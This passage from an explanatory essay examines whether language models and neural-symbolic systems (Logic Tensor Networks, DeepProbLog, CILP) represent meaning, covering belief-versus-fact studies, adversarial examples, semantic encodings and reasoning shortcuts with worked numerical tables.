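A larger study by Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested 24 language models on 13,000 questions about facts, knowledge and belief. Some questions stated a belief and asked about it, in the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" The answer is yes whether or not *p* is true. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives these averages, in which "newer" means GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later language models:

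| Measure | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| How much less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Reduction in accuracy for beliefs of a third person, such as Mary | 15.5% | 1.6% |

Zou gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that this is a myth instead of answering "10 per cent". Zou adds that reasoning models had similar problems.

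This supports Saba less than it first seems to. The language models' answers about a belief did depend on the truth value, or extension, of the sentence believed. But if the models could represent only extensions, they should have had the same trouble with Mary's beliefs. The newer ones had very little, so they must be able to separate belief from truth in at least some cases.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, suggest an explanation. They asked ten language models with public weights, including four from the 2026 Qwen 3.5 family, the question about the user's own belief. They used 18 ways of expressing a belief and 1,000 statements, half of them false. After "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones. The gap was 50 points after "I vaguely remember". After "I seriously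 doubt", however, accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements than for true ones.

In 42.9 per cent of a sample of written reasoning texts, the language models mainly checked whether the statement was true. When the statement was false, the models answered correctly in only 25.1 per cent of these texts, compared with 75.8 per cent of the others. Adding an instruction not to check facts raised average accuracy on false statements from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent across four expressions such as "I think" and "I am certain", while an instruction to check facts lowered it to 37.2 per cent.

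Nguyen and Salim conclude that the language models can do the task but confuse it with fact-checking. The size of the improvement makes this plausible. However, the correct answer was always "yes", so the instruction may have worked partly by making the models more agreeable. Nguyen and Salim also did not test leading closed systems such as Claude or GPT, so their results do not show how common the problem is in the strongest language models of late 2026.

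In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked inside neural networks for the separation between belief and reality. Their prompts described cases such as Anna believing a cup is blue when it is red. Capable language models answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight language models, notes that in earlier work, small changes to a story often made language models fail such tests. Steele and colleagues therefore varied the order of the clauses, so that a language model could not succeed just by repeating the last colour mentioned.

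The researchers found two mechanisms in language models from three families, each model with about seven billion parameters. One part of the internal state holds a colour. When they copied that part from a prompt about red into a prompt about blue, the answer changed to "red", whether the question was about Anna's belief or about reality. Another part selects which colour to report. Changing it switched the answer between the believed colour and the real one, without bringing in a colour from the other prompt.

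A system restricted to extensions would not need the second mechanism, because the cup's actual colour would be enough. The mechanism's presence is therefore good evidence against Saba's conclusion, although the experiments used a small set of simple stories and did not test cases like Lois Lane's beliefs about Superman and Clark Kent. A fair test of Saba's claim would have to include such cases.

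### Why small changes fool classifiers

In a typical adversarial attack, someone changes a dog photograph too slightly for people to notice, and a classifier then labels it "cat". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) explains this by distinguishing robust features from non-robust ones. Both kinds help predict the right label in ordinary photographs, but a tiny change to the pixels can make a non-robust feature predict the wrong one. Standard training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see.

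To test this, the researchers altered dog photographs until a neural network classified them as cats, then labelled them "cat". They did the same with other categories, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. It must have learned from the invisible patterns, so those patterns carried information about the categories.

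On this account, a vulnerable classifier follows a condition for applying "cat". Its condition agrees with ours on most ordinary photographs but not on photographs that an attacker has altered. The classifier therefore has an intension, but the wrong one. Saba is right that matching the labels is not enough, but this does not show that a network can only match labels.

Ilyas and colleagues also made a set of training pictures that kept mainly the robust features. Standard training on these pictures produced a classifier that was harder to fool, although it still operated on numbers. If numerical representation fully explained why classifiers can be fooled, changing the pictures should have made no difference.

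Later work suggests that non-robust features are only part of the explanation. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that some attacks succeed without adding any pattern that helps a new network classify ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as filling in missing parts of pictures, so these features may be tied to a particular way of training. None of these findings depends on whether networks can represent intensions.

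### A language model built from symbols

Like language models, Saba's alternative would work out what words mean from how people use them, but it would record the results as symbols instead of weights. The first step is to identify which descriptions make sense. People can speak of a delicious apple or a delicious cake but not of a delicious Thursday, so apples and cakes probably share a category, perhaps food. Computers, cars and couches can all be assembled, but only computers and cars can be on or off, which suggests a broad category for all three and a narrower one for machines. Comparing the sets of things that different descriptions apply to would reveal a hierarchy of categories, which Saba regards as the ontology implicit in ordinary language.

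Each word would also have entries along several "dimensions of meaning". A book can have the property of popularity, be the object of reading and be the agent of influencing people. To collect these entries, Saba asks GPT-4 to fill gaps in sentences such as "Everyone likes to read a [MASK] book". The 2024 paper gives each answer a weight, so "popular" might have 0.9 and "educational" 0.8. A program could then compare two words by how much their entries overlap, and a person could see why it rated them similar.

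This would make the system easier to inspect than a network, but would not give it intensions in Carnap's sense. The entries record what people can sensibly say about a thing, not what makes a word apply to it. People can sensibly call either a horse or a donkey heavy, hungry or stubborn, and even a longer list of such descriptions might not let a program distinguish them. The system would be "ontologically grounded" only in that its words belong to a hierarchy of categories. Putnam's permutations would leave that hierarchy intact while changing what every word referred to.

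There is also little evidence that the proposal works. The 2024 paper's introduction says it will show that the symbolic entries outperform standard word vectors on a word-similarity test, but the paper reports no scores. It defers reasoning with the ontology to later work, so it does not show that the system would avoid the mistakes about Madrid or Olga. Because GPT-4 supplies the entries, the system would also depend on what a neural network had already learned about how people use words.

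## How do neural-symbolic systems interpret logical symbols?

Saba would use a neural network only to collect information for a separate symbolic system, but many neural-symbolic systems join the two more closely. A network called the concept extractor turns raw input, such as a photograph, into values for named concepts, such as "dog". Logical rules then connect the concepts to one another and to the final answer. Designers hope the rules will supply knowledge missing from the training examples and the network will link the concepts to the input, which axioms alone don't do.

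Researchers in this field use the word "grounding" for three different things:

- connecting a symbol to what it stands for, as in Harnad's symbol grounding problem;
- mapping logical symbols to vectors and functions, called numerical interpretation here;
- replacing variables with constants, which turns "every dog is an animal" into "if Rex is a dog, Rex is an animal".

Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, use "grounding" only for the second sense and call the third "instantiation". They liken the challenge of linking symbols to data to Harnad's problem, but a numerical interpretation does not by itself solve that problem. A program can map the symbol *rex* to the vector (0.3, 0.8) even if neither has any connection to a dog.

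### Axioms that can be partly true

Logic Tensor Networks train neural networks to make a set of axioms as nearly true as possible. The numerical interpretation has three parts:

- Each constant stands for a vector or a larger array of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph.
- Each function symbol, such as "the age of", stands for a function from arrays to arrays.
- Each predicate stands for a function from arrays to numbers between 0 (false) and 1 (true). A neural network usually computes this function.

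Designers can fix the interpretations of some symbols and let training find the rest. For example, they might fix *photo1* as a particular array of pixels and let a network learn the interpretation of "is a dog".

Since a sentence can be partly true, the logical connectives become arithmetic. If *A* has the truth value *a* and *B* has the truth value *b*, then:

| Sentence | Truth value |
|---|---|
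| not *A* | 1 − *a* |
| *A* and *B* | *ab* |
| *A* or *B* | *a* + *b* − *ab* |
| if *A* then *B* | 1 − *a* + *ab* |

When *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, these formulas give the usual truth tables. Badreddine and colleagues chose them partly because they work well in training, while some others often fail to indicate how the network should change.

Take the axiom "every dog is an animal" and photographs of the dog, the cat and the rug from the earlier knowledge base. Suppose a half-trained network gives these values:

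| Photograph | "is a dog" | "is an animal" | "if it is a dog, it is an animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 − 0.9 + 0.54 = 0.64 |
| Cat | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.2 + 0.10 = 0.90 |
| Rug | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 − 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.92 |

To get the truth value of the whole axiom, we combine the last column. For *n* instances with truth values *a*₁ to *aₙ*, the formula for "every" is

1 − ( (1/*n*) Σ (1 − *aᵢ*)^*p* )^(1/*p*).

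The three instances fall short of full truth by 0.36, 0.10 and 0.08. With *p* = 2, the average of the squares of these numbers is about 0.049, and its square root is about 0.22, so the axiom has a truth value of about 0.78.

The designer chooses *p*, which determines how much a single exception counts and therefore what "every" means. With *p* = 1 the formula gives the plain average, 0.82, and as *p* grows the result approaches the lowest value, 0.64. Badreddine and colleagues acknowledge that the formula expresses "some" when *p* is low and "most" when it is higher.

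Training combines the truth values of all the axioms into one score and adjusts the networks to raise it. For the dog photograph, training pushes "is an animal" up and "is a dog" down at the same time. Raising "is an animal" from 0.6 to 0.7 would raise the implication from 0.64 to 0.73, while lowering "is a dog" from 0.9 to 0.8 would raise it only to 0.68.

The second direction is risky because a network that gives every photograph 0 for "is a dog" makes the axiom completely true. Designers therefore add labelled facts, such as "photo 1 shows a dog", which also count as axioms.

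Neural-symbolic systems can also restrict a rule to the objects that meet its condition. In one example from Badreddine and colleagues, two of three objects meet the condition, and the conclusion has truth values of 0.7 and 0.8 for them. Averaging over just these two objects gives 0.75. Averaging the implication over all three gives 0.83, because the implication has a truth value of 1 for the object that fails the condition. In classical logic, the restricted rule and the implication over all objects are equivalent.

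Other familiar equivalences fail. If "photo 1 shows a dog" has the value 0.9, then "photo 1 shows a dog and photo 1 shows a dog" has the value 0.81. "Photo 1 shows a dog or it doesn't", which is always true in classical logic, has the value 0.91.

Deciding what follows from the axioms is also harder. In classical logic, a conclusion follows if it is true in every model of the axioms, but training finds only one numerical interpretation at a time. A sentence that is true in this interpretation might be false in another that fits the axioms equally well. Badreddine and colleagues recommend searching for a counterexample, which is an interpretation that satisfies the axioms to a chosen level but not the conclusion. Finding one shows that the conclusion does not follow. If the search finds none, they assume that it does, although the search may have missed one.

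Putnam's permutations apply here too. If a system learns the vectors for *rex* and *tom* as well as the predicates, we can swap the two vectors and adjust the predicates to match. Designers can prevent this swap by fixing *rex* as the pixels of a photograph of Rex.

### Adding handwritten digits

Degrees of truth suit a vague word such as "hot". A smudged handwritten digit is uncertain rather than vague, because the writer meant either a 1 or a 7. DeepProbLog, a system that Robin Manhaeve, Luc De Raedt and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses probabilities to represent this kind of uncertainty.

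A DeepProbLog program contains ordinary logical rules and neural predicates, whose probabilities come from a network. In the standard example, the program receives pictures of two handwritten digits and has to find their sum. It needs one rule:

*The sum of pictures X and Y is s if X shows the digit a, Y shows the digit b, and a + b = s.*

"Shows the digit" is the neural predicate. For each picture, the network gives the ten digits probabilities that add up to 1. The network does not have to learn addition, because the rule specifies how to add.

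Suppose the network gives the first picture a probability of 0.7 for 1, 0.2 for 2 and 0.1 for 7. It gives the second 0.6 for 2, 0.3 for 1 and 0.1 for 3. Four pairs of digits add up to 3:

| First digit | Second digit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 × 0.1 = 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 |

The probability that the sum is 3 is therefore 0.48. In general, if *p*₁(*a*) and *p*₂(*b*) are the network's probabilities for the two pictures,

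P(sum = *s*) = Σ *p*₁(*a*) *p*₂(*b*), over all pairs with *a* + *b* = *s*.

The multiplication assumes that the two readings are independent, so that learning one digit would not change the probabilities for the other.

Each of the 100 possible pairs of digits works like a small possible world. The rule determines the sum in each world, and the network gives each world a probability. "The sum of the two pictures" therefore has an intension in Carnap's sense, a function from worlds to numbers, which the programmer wrote in advance.

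The training examples give only the correct sum, not the digits. If the correct sum is 3, training adjusts the network to raise the probability of that sum above 0.48. A 0.01 increase in the probability that the first picture shows a 1 adds 0.006 to the probability of the sum, while the same increase for a 2 adds only 0.003. Training therefore favours the reading that fits better with the other picture. Over many examples, the network can learn to recognise unlabelled digits. However, the sums constrain the digits only through the rule, so if the examples are too few or too similar, a wrong reading of the digits may fit them just as well.

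Unlike fuzzy truth values, these probabilities obey classical logic. The probability that a picture either shows a 1 or doesn't is exactly 1, and repeating a statement does not make it less probable. A drawback is that the number of worlds grows quickly, from 100 for two pictures to ten billion for ten, although a program can often avoid considering each world separately.

### When does a network encode a knowledge base?

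Both systems push a network towards satisfying a set of rules, but researchers have had several definitions of success. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, proposed a single definition that covers many methods. It has three ingredients:

1. The state of a network is the list of its neurons' current values. An encoding function *i* takes each state to a set of interpretations, where an interpretation makes each sentence of the language true or false.
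2. The limit states are those that the network settles into or keeps returning to.
3. An aggregation function combines the sets for all the limit states into a single set, *M*_N. In practice it takes either their union or their intersection.

Let *M*_L be the set of models of a knowledge base *L*. The network is a neural model of *L* if *M*_N is a non-empty subset of *M*_L. It is a semantic encoding of *L* if, in addition, the sentences true in every member of *M*_N are exactly those that follow from *L*.

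Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrate this with a network of two neurons, *A* and *B*. We can let *A* stand for "Rex has a heart" and *B* for "Rex has a kidney", with 1 (on) for true and 0 (off) for false. At each step, a neuron starts from 2, subtracts 1 if it was on, and subtracts 1.5 if the other neuron was on. It turns on if the result is at least 0.

| State (*A*, *B*) | Result for *A* | Result for *B* | Next state |
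|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | (0, 0) |

Wherever it starts, the network ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Together, these two states represent the interpretations in which Rex has both organs or neither, which are exactly the models of "Rex has a heart if and only if he has a kidney". The network is therefore a semantic encoding of that sentence.

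A network that always settled on (1, 1) would be a neural model of the same sentence but not a semantic encoding of it. "Rex has a heart" would be true in the network's only limit state, although the sentence does not imply that he has one. The encoding also depends on the aggregation used. No interpretation belongs to both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so if intersection replaced union, *M*_N would be empty and the alternating network would encode nothing.

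Using one neuron per sentence is impractical for photographs, because every possible photograph would need its own neuron for "this shows a dog". Logic Tensor Networks and similar systems instead use the input neurons to specify the photograph and an output neuron to give the sentence's truth value for that photograph. Each input-output pair determines one fact, and the intersection combines all the facts.

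The definition depends heavily on the encoding function. If that function were unrestricted, a network with a single stable state would encode every consistent knowledge base, because a designer could map that state to the knowledge base's models. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) compare this to Searle's remark that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar, if we can match the wall's states to the program's however we like.

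Requiring each neuron to stand for one sentence blocks this trick but does not determine which sentence. The two neurons would encode "the lamp is on if and only if the switch is down" equally well. A semantic encoding therefore guarantees a pattern of truth values but does not determine what the sentences are about. According to the 2025 paper, researchers still lack general conditions for when an encoding function is relevant to the data.

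### When do rules help a network learn?

d'Avila Garcez and Odense also distinguish ways of putting knowledge into a network. In a strong encoding, the designer sets the connection strengths so that the network provably implements the rules, but later training on examples may erase them. In a soft encoding, such as a Logic Tensor Network, training rewards the network for satisfying the rules. If the rules conflict with the data, the network may end up with a compromise that fully satisfies neither. In a hard encoding, the network's design enforces a rule whatever the connection strengths are. For example, an output layer that always selects exactly one category guarantees that no photograph counts as both a dog and a cat.

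On this account, even ordinary training is a soft encoding, because each labelled photograph amounts to a sentence such as "photo 1 shows a dog". These sentences have many models, which agree on the labelled photographs and differ on new ones. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer one model over another. A network generalises because it tends to give similar inputs similar labels.

This leads to a precise account of when a rule should help. Suppose that training on the data alone leads to the correct interpretation with probability *P*(correct), and to some interpretation that satisfies a certain true rule with probability *P*(rule). If adding the rule only removes the interpretations that break it, and leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged, the new probability of learning the correct interpretation is

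*P*(correct) / *P*(rule).

Suppose the data fit four interpretations and training is equally likely to reach any of them. The chance of learning the correct one is ¼. A true rule that excludes two of the others raises this chance to ¼ ÷ ½ = ½, where the divisor, *P*(rule), is the chance that training without the rule reaches an interpretation that satisfies it. If the data already exclude everything that the rule excludes, *P*(rule) is 1 and the rule adds nothing. If training favours simple interpretations, as many researchers believe, the most useful rules are those that exclude simple but wrong ones.

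This argument for robustness is better defined than the general hope that logic will make a network sensible. But it depends on the assumption about relative chances, which d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn may fail. Adding a rule can change training in complicated ways, and may even make the correct interpretation harder to reach. They offer the formula as a goal for designers of training methods and don't claim that it describes how existing methods behave.

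### Choosing an interpretation

A designer who writes rules about dogs or digits has already decided what the problem is about. Given two handwritten letters, the digit program would still output probabilities for digits. Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty*, argue that deciding what a problem is about requires a different kind of reasoning.

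Their example is a story that begins "Max fell. John pushed him." Listeners assume that the push came first and caused the fall, although nobody has said so. If it then turns out that John pushed what was left of Max over a cliff, they reverse the order. If Max and John are fish, the listener may not know what to think. Besold and colleagues call this reasoning *to* an interpretation, and contrast it with reasoning *from* an interpretation once the listener has one. The argument runs as follows:

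1. A probability model needs a fixed list of propositions, and the relations between them, before it can assign any numbers.
2. At the start of a story, a listener does not know which propositions it will involve. Context, background knowledge and the speaker's goals decide this as the story goes on.
3. So some other kind of reasoning has to choose the interpretation first.
4. Logic programs can do this, because they build up an interpretation step by step and revise it when new information arrives.

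Besold and colleagues call probability models extensional because they define predicates as sets, and logic programs intensional because they define predicates by procedures. They conclude that extensional systems depend on intensional ones. They add that an extensional system can record when someone achieves a goal, but cannot capture how a person adapts a goal to changing circumstances.

These labels come from psychology and do not match Carnap's. A probability model covers many possible outcomes, so it can give "Rex has a heart" and "Rex has a kidney" different probabilities even if every actual creature has both organs or neither. It therefore represents more than actual extensions. The procedures in a logic program are closer to Tichý's notion of meaning.

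The argument is stronger as a point about vocabulary, because someone has to choose the propositions before a probability model can use them, and the model provides no justification for that choice. It is less clear that the choice requires logic. Language models now follow stories like the one about Max using probabilities for tokens rather than for a fixed list of propositions. Besold and colleagues treat the success of such systems as irrelevant to their argument. They could reply that a language model must still arrive at an interpretation somehow, and that its token probabilities do not explain how.

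### The essay and the library

A psychology experiment called the suppression task shows how a new interpretation can cancel a conclusion. People are told that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Nearly everyone concludes that she will study in the library. In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne found that fewer than half did so when they were also told that she will study there if the library stays open. In classical logic the conclusion still follows, because adding a premise cannot cancel a valid inference.

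Besold and colleagues explain a similar case, in which pressing the brake slows a car unless there is ice on the road. Applied to the essay, their method starts with a program of two lines:

- *essay*
- *essay* ∧ ¬*ab* → *study*

The second line means "if she has an essay and nothing is abnormal, she will study in the library". The symbol *ab* covers every possible exception to the rule, and it is false by default unless there is evidence of an exception. Under this closed-world assumption, the listener doesn't have to rule out floods, illness and fire. The program's rules are also treated as complete, so the arrow means "if and only if". Since *essay* is true and *ab* is false, *study* is true.

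If someone then mentions that the library may be closed, the program gains a third line:

- *closed* → *ab*

Now *ab* is true if and only if the library is closed, but the program contains nothing about whether the library is closed. For such cases, Besold and colleagues use a logic with a third truth value, *u*, meaning "currently indeterminate". The negation of *u* is *u*. A sentence with "and" is true if both parts are true, false if at least one part is false, and *u* otherwise.

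| What the listener knows | *closed* | *ab* | *study* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has mentioned closing | not in the program | false | true |
| The library may be closed | *u* | *u* | *u* |
| The library is closed | true | true | false |
| The library is open | false | false | true |

In the second row, the program withdraws the conclusion that she will study without concluding that she won't. The value *u* means that later information may make the statement true or false. It is not a probability or a degree of truth such as 0.5. The closed-world assumption also can't apply to exceptions. If the program assumed that *closed* was false until proved true, it would still conclude that she will study.

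A small network can compute the same table. It needs two neurons for each sentence, one for "true" and one for "false", and if both are off, the sentence has the value *u*. Each neuron below counts how many of its inputs are on and turns on if the count reaches its threshold:

| Neuron | Inputs | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *ab* is true | *closed* is true | 1 |
| *ab* is false | *closed* is false | 1 |
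| *study* is true | *essay* is true; *ab* is false | 2 |
| *study* is false | *essay* is false; *ab* is true | 1 |

The neuron for "*essay* is true" is on throughout. When the library may be closed, both neurons for *closed* are off, so both neurons for *ab* stay off. "*Study* is true" then stays off because it needs two active inputs and has only one. "*Study* is false" also stays off, since none of its inputs is active and it needs one, so *study* is *u*. If the listener learns that the library is open, "*closed* is false" turns on, then "*ab* is false", and then "*study* is true". To represent the original program, in which nobody has mentioned closing, the designer keeps "*ab* is false" on.

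If each sentence had only one neuron, "off" would have to mean both false and unknown. The network would then treat the library as open even when it may be closed, and keep the conclusion, whereas people withdraw it.

### Building rules into a network

Besold and colleagues use CILP (Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming), a general method for translating logic programs into neural networks. Each rule gets its own neuron in a middle layer, which turns on only when all the rule's conditions hold. An output neuron turns on when at least one of its rule neurons does. The outputs feed back in as inputs until the network settles. Researchers have proved that, for suitable programs, the network settles on the same answer as the program.

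Besold and colleagues extended CILP to obligations and tested it on rules for robot footballers, such as a ban on using the hands with an exception for the goalkeeper. They built 20 rules into a network, trained it, and tested it on cases from six other rules. A second network of the same size started from random connection strengths, and its training included examples of the 20 rules. The scores were close:

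| Measure | Rules built in | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with every output correct | 5.38% | 5.13% |
| Individual outputs correct | 49.19% | 45.25% |

The scores stayed low with 22 rules built in but rose sharply with 24 and 26, peaking at 91.18 and 98.01 per cent on the two measures. But the run with all 26 rules left no unseen rules to test, so its score measures performance only on training examples. These preliminary results are better evidence that a network can keep its built-in rules than that those rules help it learn others.

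In a more encouraging experiment, the researchers left out the priorities that determine when a special rule overrides a general one, and trained the network on examples of both ordinary and special cases. On new cases that called for the special rule, the network scored 95, 93 and 87 per cent for three rules. Training can therefore fill in some priorities that designers have not written down, at least where they have named the relevant circumstances.

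### What the designer still has to decide

The guarantees of these methods concern the relation between rules and numbers, so each leaves some choices about meaning to people:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Networks | A truth value for each axiom under the trained interpretation, though not that this value reaches 1 | The axioms, the arithmetic for "if" and "every", and the data that tie constants to things |
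| DeepProbLog | The correct probability for each answer, given the rules and the network's probabilities | The rules, the list of possible concept values, and examples varied enough to exclude wrong readings |
| Semantic encoding | That what holds in the network's limit states is exactly what follows from the knowledge base | The encoding function, the aggregation, and what the sentences are about |
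| CILP | The same answers as a suitable logic program, until further training changes the network | The rules, their known exceptions, and which sentences to treat as false without evidence |

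## How can a system give right answers with wrong concepts?

Suppose an engineer builds a self-driving car around one rule: stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A neural network classifies each camera picture by whether it shows a pedestrian and whether it shows a red light. The engineer trains the network on pictures labelled only "stop" or "go". The network could learn to output "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, and never output "pedestrian". The car would still make the right decision for every picture, because either output makes it stop.

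Suppose the network now drives an ambulance, which in an emergency may go through a red light if no pedestrian is on the road. A pedestrian steps out, but the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", so the ambulance drives on. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) used this example to explain reasoning shortcuts, which are wrong assignments of concepts to inputs that still yield correct final answers in training.

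The shortcut does no harm while the car keeps its original rule and only has to stop and go correctly. According to the overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), it causes problems when someone changes the rule, reuses the concepts in a formal safety proof, or relies on them for an explanation. If the car stopped for a pedestrian and a passenger asked why, the explanation would mention a red light that wasn't there.

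### Swapping 0 and 1

Most research on reasoning shortcuts concerns systems like DeepProbLog, in which a concept extractor identifies concepts in the input and an inference layer applies the rules to them to produce a label. The training examples usually contain inputs and labels but no concepts, because having people annotate every concept is expensive. Training therefore corrects the extractor only when its concepts lead to a wrong label.

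In a small example, each input is a pair of pictures, and each picture shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The label is "yes" if the two digits differ and "no" if they are the same. A single extractor reads the pictures one at a time. Suppose it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| Digits shown | Digits read | "They differ": correct answer | "They differ": system's answer | "Both are 1": correct answer | "Both are 1": system's answer |
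|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no | no | no | **yes** |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no | no | yes | **no** |

The swapped extractor gets all four training labels right. If an engineer keeps the extractor but changes the rule to "both are 1", the system gets two of the four cases wrong.

More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because there are only four pairs of digits. Carnap's linguists could find out what "Pferd" meant by asking about a new case, but here the mistake shows up only when we ask a new question. The network starts with random connection strengths, and swapping 0 and 1 leaves the labels unchanged, so training should produce the swapped extractor about as often as the correct one.

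The result changes if the label is the sum of the two digits. Reading 0 as 1 would turn 0 + 0 into 2, and training would correct the error. Training also corrects misreadings of all ten digits if the examples include every pair. For a pair that shows the same digit *d* twice, the correct sum is 2*d*. An extractor that reads *d* as *e* gives 2*e*, which is correct only if *e* = *d*, so it must read every digit correctly.

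This argument holds only if one extractor reads each picture separately. A network that took in both pictures at once could read "3, 1" as "1, 3" and still get every sum right.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues gave a formula in 2023 for the number of shortcuts in a task. Let *g* be the true concepts in an input, such as (0, 1), and let α(*g*) be the concepts that the extractor outputs for it. Let β be the function that takes concepts to a label according to the rules. The extractor fits the training data if

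β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every combination *g* in the training data.

The correct function α, which leaves every *g* unchanged, meets this condition, so the number of shortcuts is the number of functions that meet it, minus one. The formula assumes that each input shows definite concepts and that the rules give each combination of concepts exactly one label.

Suppose the rule is again "they differ", but the network sees both pictures at once. Each of the four pairs has two readings that give the right label. For example, the network can read (0, 0) as (0, 0) or (1, 1). This makes 2⁴ = 16 functions that label every pair correctly, of which 15 are shortcuts. If one extractor reads each picture separately, there are only four possible functions. The two that read every picture as 0 or every picture as 1 fail. That leaves the correct extractor and one shortcut, which swaps 0 and 1.

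In general, if *M* combinations of concepts have the same label, they multiply the number of functions that fit by *M* to the power *M*. Suppose the car also detects green lights, and may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Then one of the eight combinations means "go" and the other seven mean "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 functions fit, and all but one are shortcuts. Most would be bizarre, but they fit because a "stop" label doesn't reveal which of the seven combinations is present.

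The formula counts only extractors that always give the same reading of a given combination. An extractor can also divide its probability between several readings that all give the right label. Marconato and colleagues report a proof that, for DeepProbLog and many similar systems, these mixed shortcuts are also impossible if the count is zero.

The number of these shortcuts does not depend on how a system reasons. DeepProbLog uses probabilities and Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth, but when the extractor assigns concepts with certainty, both apply the rules as ordinary logic would. Switching from one to the other therefore does not remove the shortcuts.

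### Four causes

An engineer can change four things in the formula. The first is the knowledge, meaning the rules. With two concepts *A* and *B*, each 0 or 1, the rule "the label is 2*A* + *B*" gives each of the four combinations a different label, so there are no shortcuts. The rule "the label is *A* or *B*" gives three of them the same label, so a network can confuse those three without getting the label wrong.

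The training data also affects how many wrong readings give right answers. Suppose it contains only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and one extractor reads every picture. There are ten ways to read the 4 and the 5 so that they add up to 9, and six ways to read the 3 and the 2 so that they add up to 5. That makes 60 readings, of which 59 are wrong. Adding two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, excludes all 59. The first fixes the reading of the 5, and therefore of the 4. The second then fixes the 3, and therefore the 2.

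The third cause is the loss, the score that training minimises. An ordinary loss penalises only wrong labels. Engineers can add a penalty for failing to redraw the input from its concepts. This penalises reading both 2 and 5 as 4, because no single drawing matches both. It doesn't rule out swapping 0 and 1, because the network that redraws the input can learn to draw a 0 whenever the concept is 1.

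The last is the family of functions the network can learn. When the network read each picture separately, the number of shortcuts fell from 15 to one, with the same rules and data.

### What can theory guarantee?

Suppose that a label in the training data fits more than one combination of concepts, and that the network can learn any function. Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that some concept extractor then gets every label right while its concepts are arbitrarily wrong, and that even infinite data does not rule it out. The theorem does not show that training will find such an extractor.

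Wang and colleagues (2023) give a more encouraging result for systems in which one extractor reads each part of the input separately. They test a rule by putting the same value in every position and checking whether each value gives a different result. Addition passes because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums. The rule "they differ" fails because it gives "no" for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). When a rule passes, an extractor that gets enough labels right must also get most of the concepts right, whereas a rule that fails allows an extractor to get every label right and every concept wrong.

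The guarantee weakens as the number of pictures in each input grows. With *k* pictures, the limit on the concept error is proportional to the *k*th root of the label error. For two pictures, ignoring constant factors, a label error of 1 per cent could come with a concept error of 10 per cent. The proof relies on inputs where the network misclassifies the same digit in every position, and these are rare.

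Engineers can also check before training whether a set of rules allows only the intended reading. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) describe a program that does this in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. In their first example, a network sees pictures of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and training requires only that its readings of the 0 and the 3 add up to 3, and that its readings of the 1 and the 2 do too. Eight ways to read the pictures satisfy these rules and use each digit once. If someone labels the 1, two remain. (Takemura and colleagues say four, which is the number when several pictures may be read as the same digit.) Labeling the 0 or the 3 as well leaves only the intended reading.

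Checking only for swaps of two concepts can miss mix-ups that still give right answers. Takemura and colleagues prove this with arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, and it is also true of rock, paper, scissors. Suppose the label is which player wins. Swapping any two moves gives some wrong results, but reading rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock leaves every result correct.

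Checking for shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every large case. Counting the shortcuts exactly is thought to be harder still. The number of labels needed to remove the ambiguity can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of readings, but in the worst case somebody may have to label every concept in doubt.

### The Sudoku solver that had seen the answers

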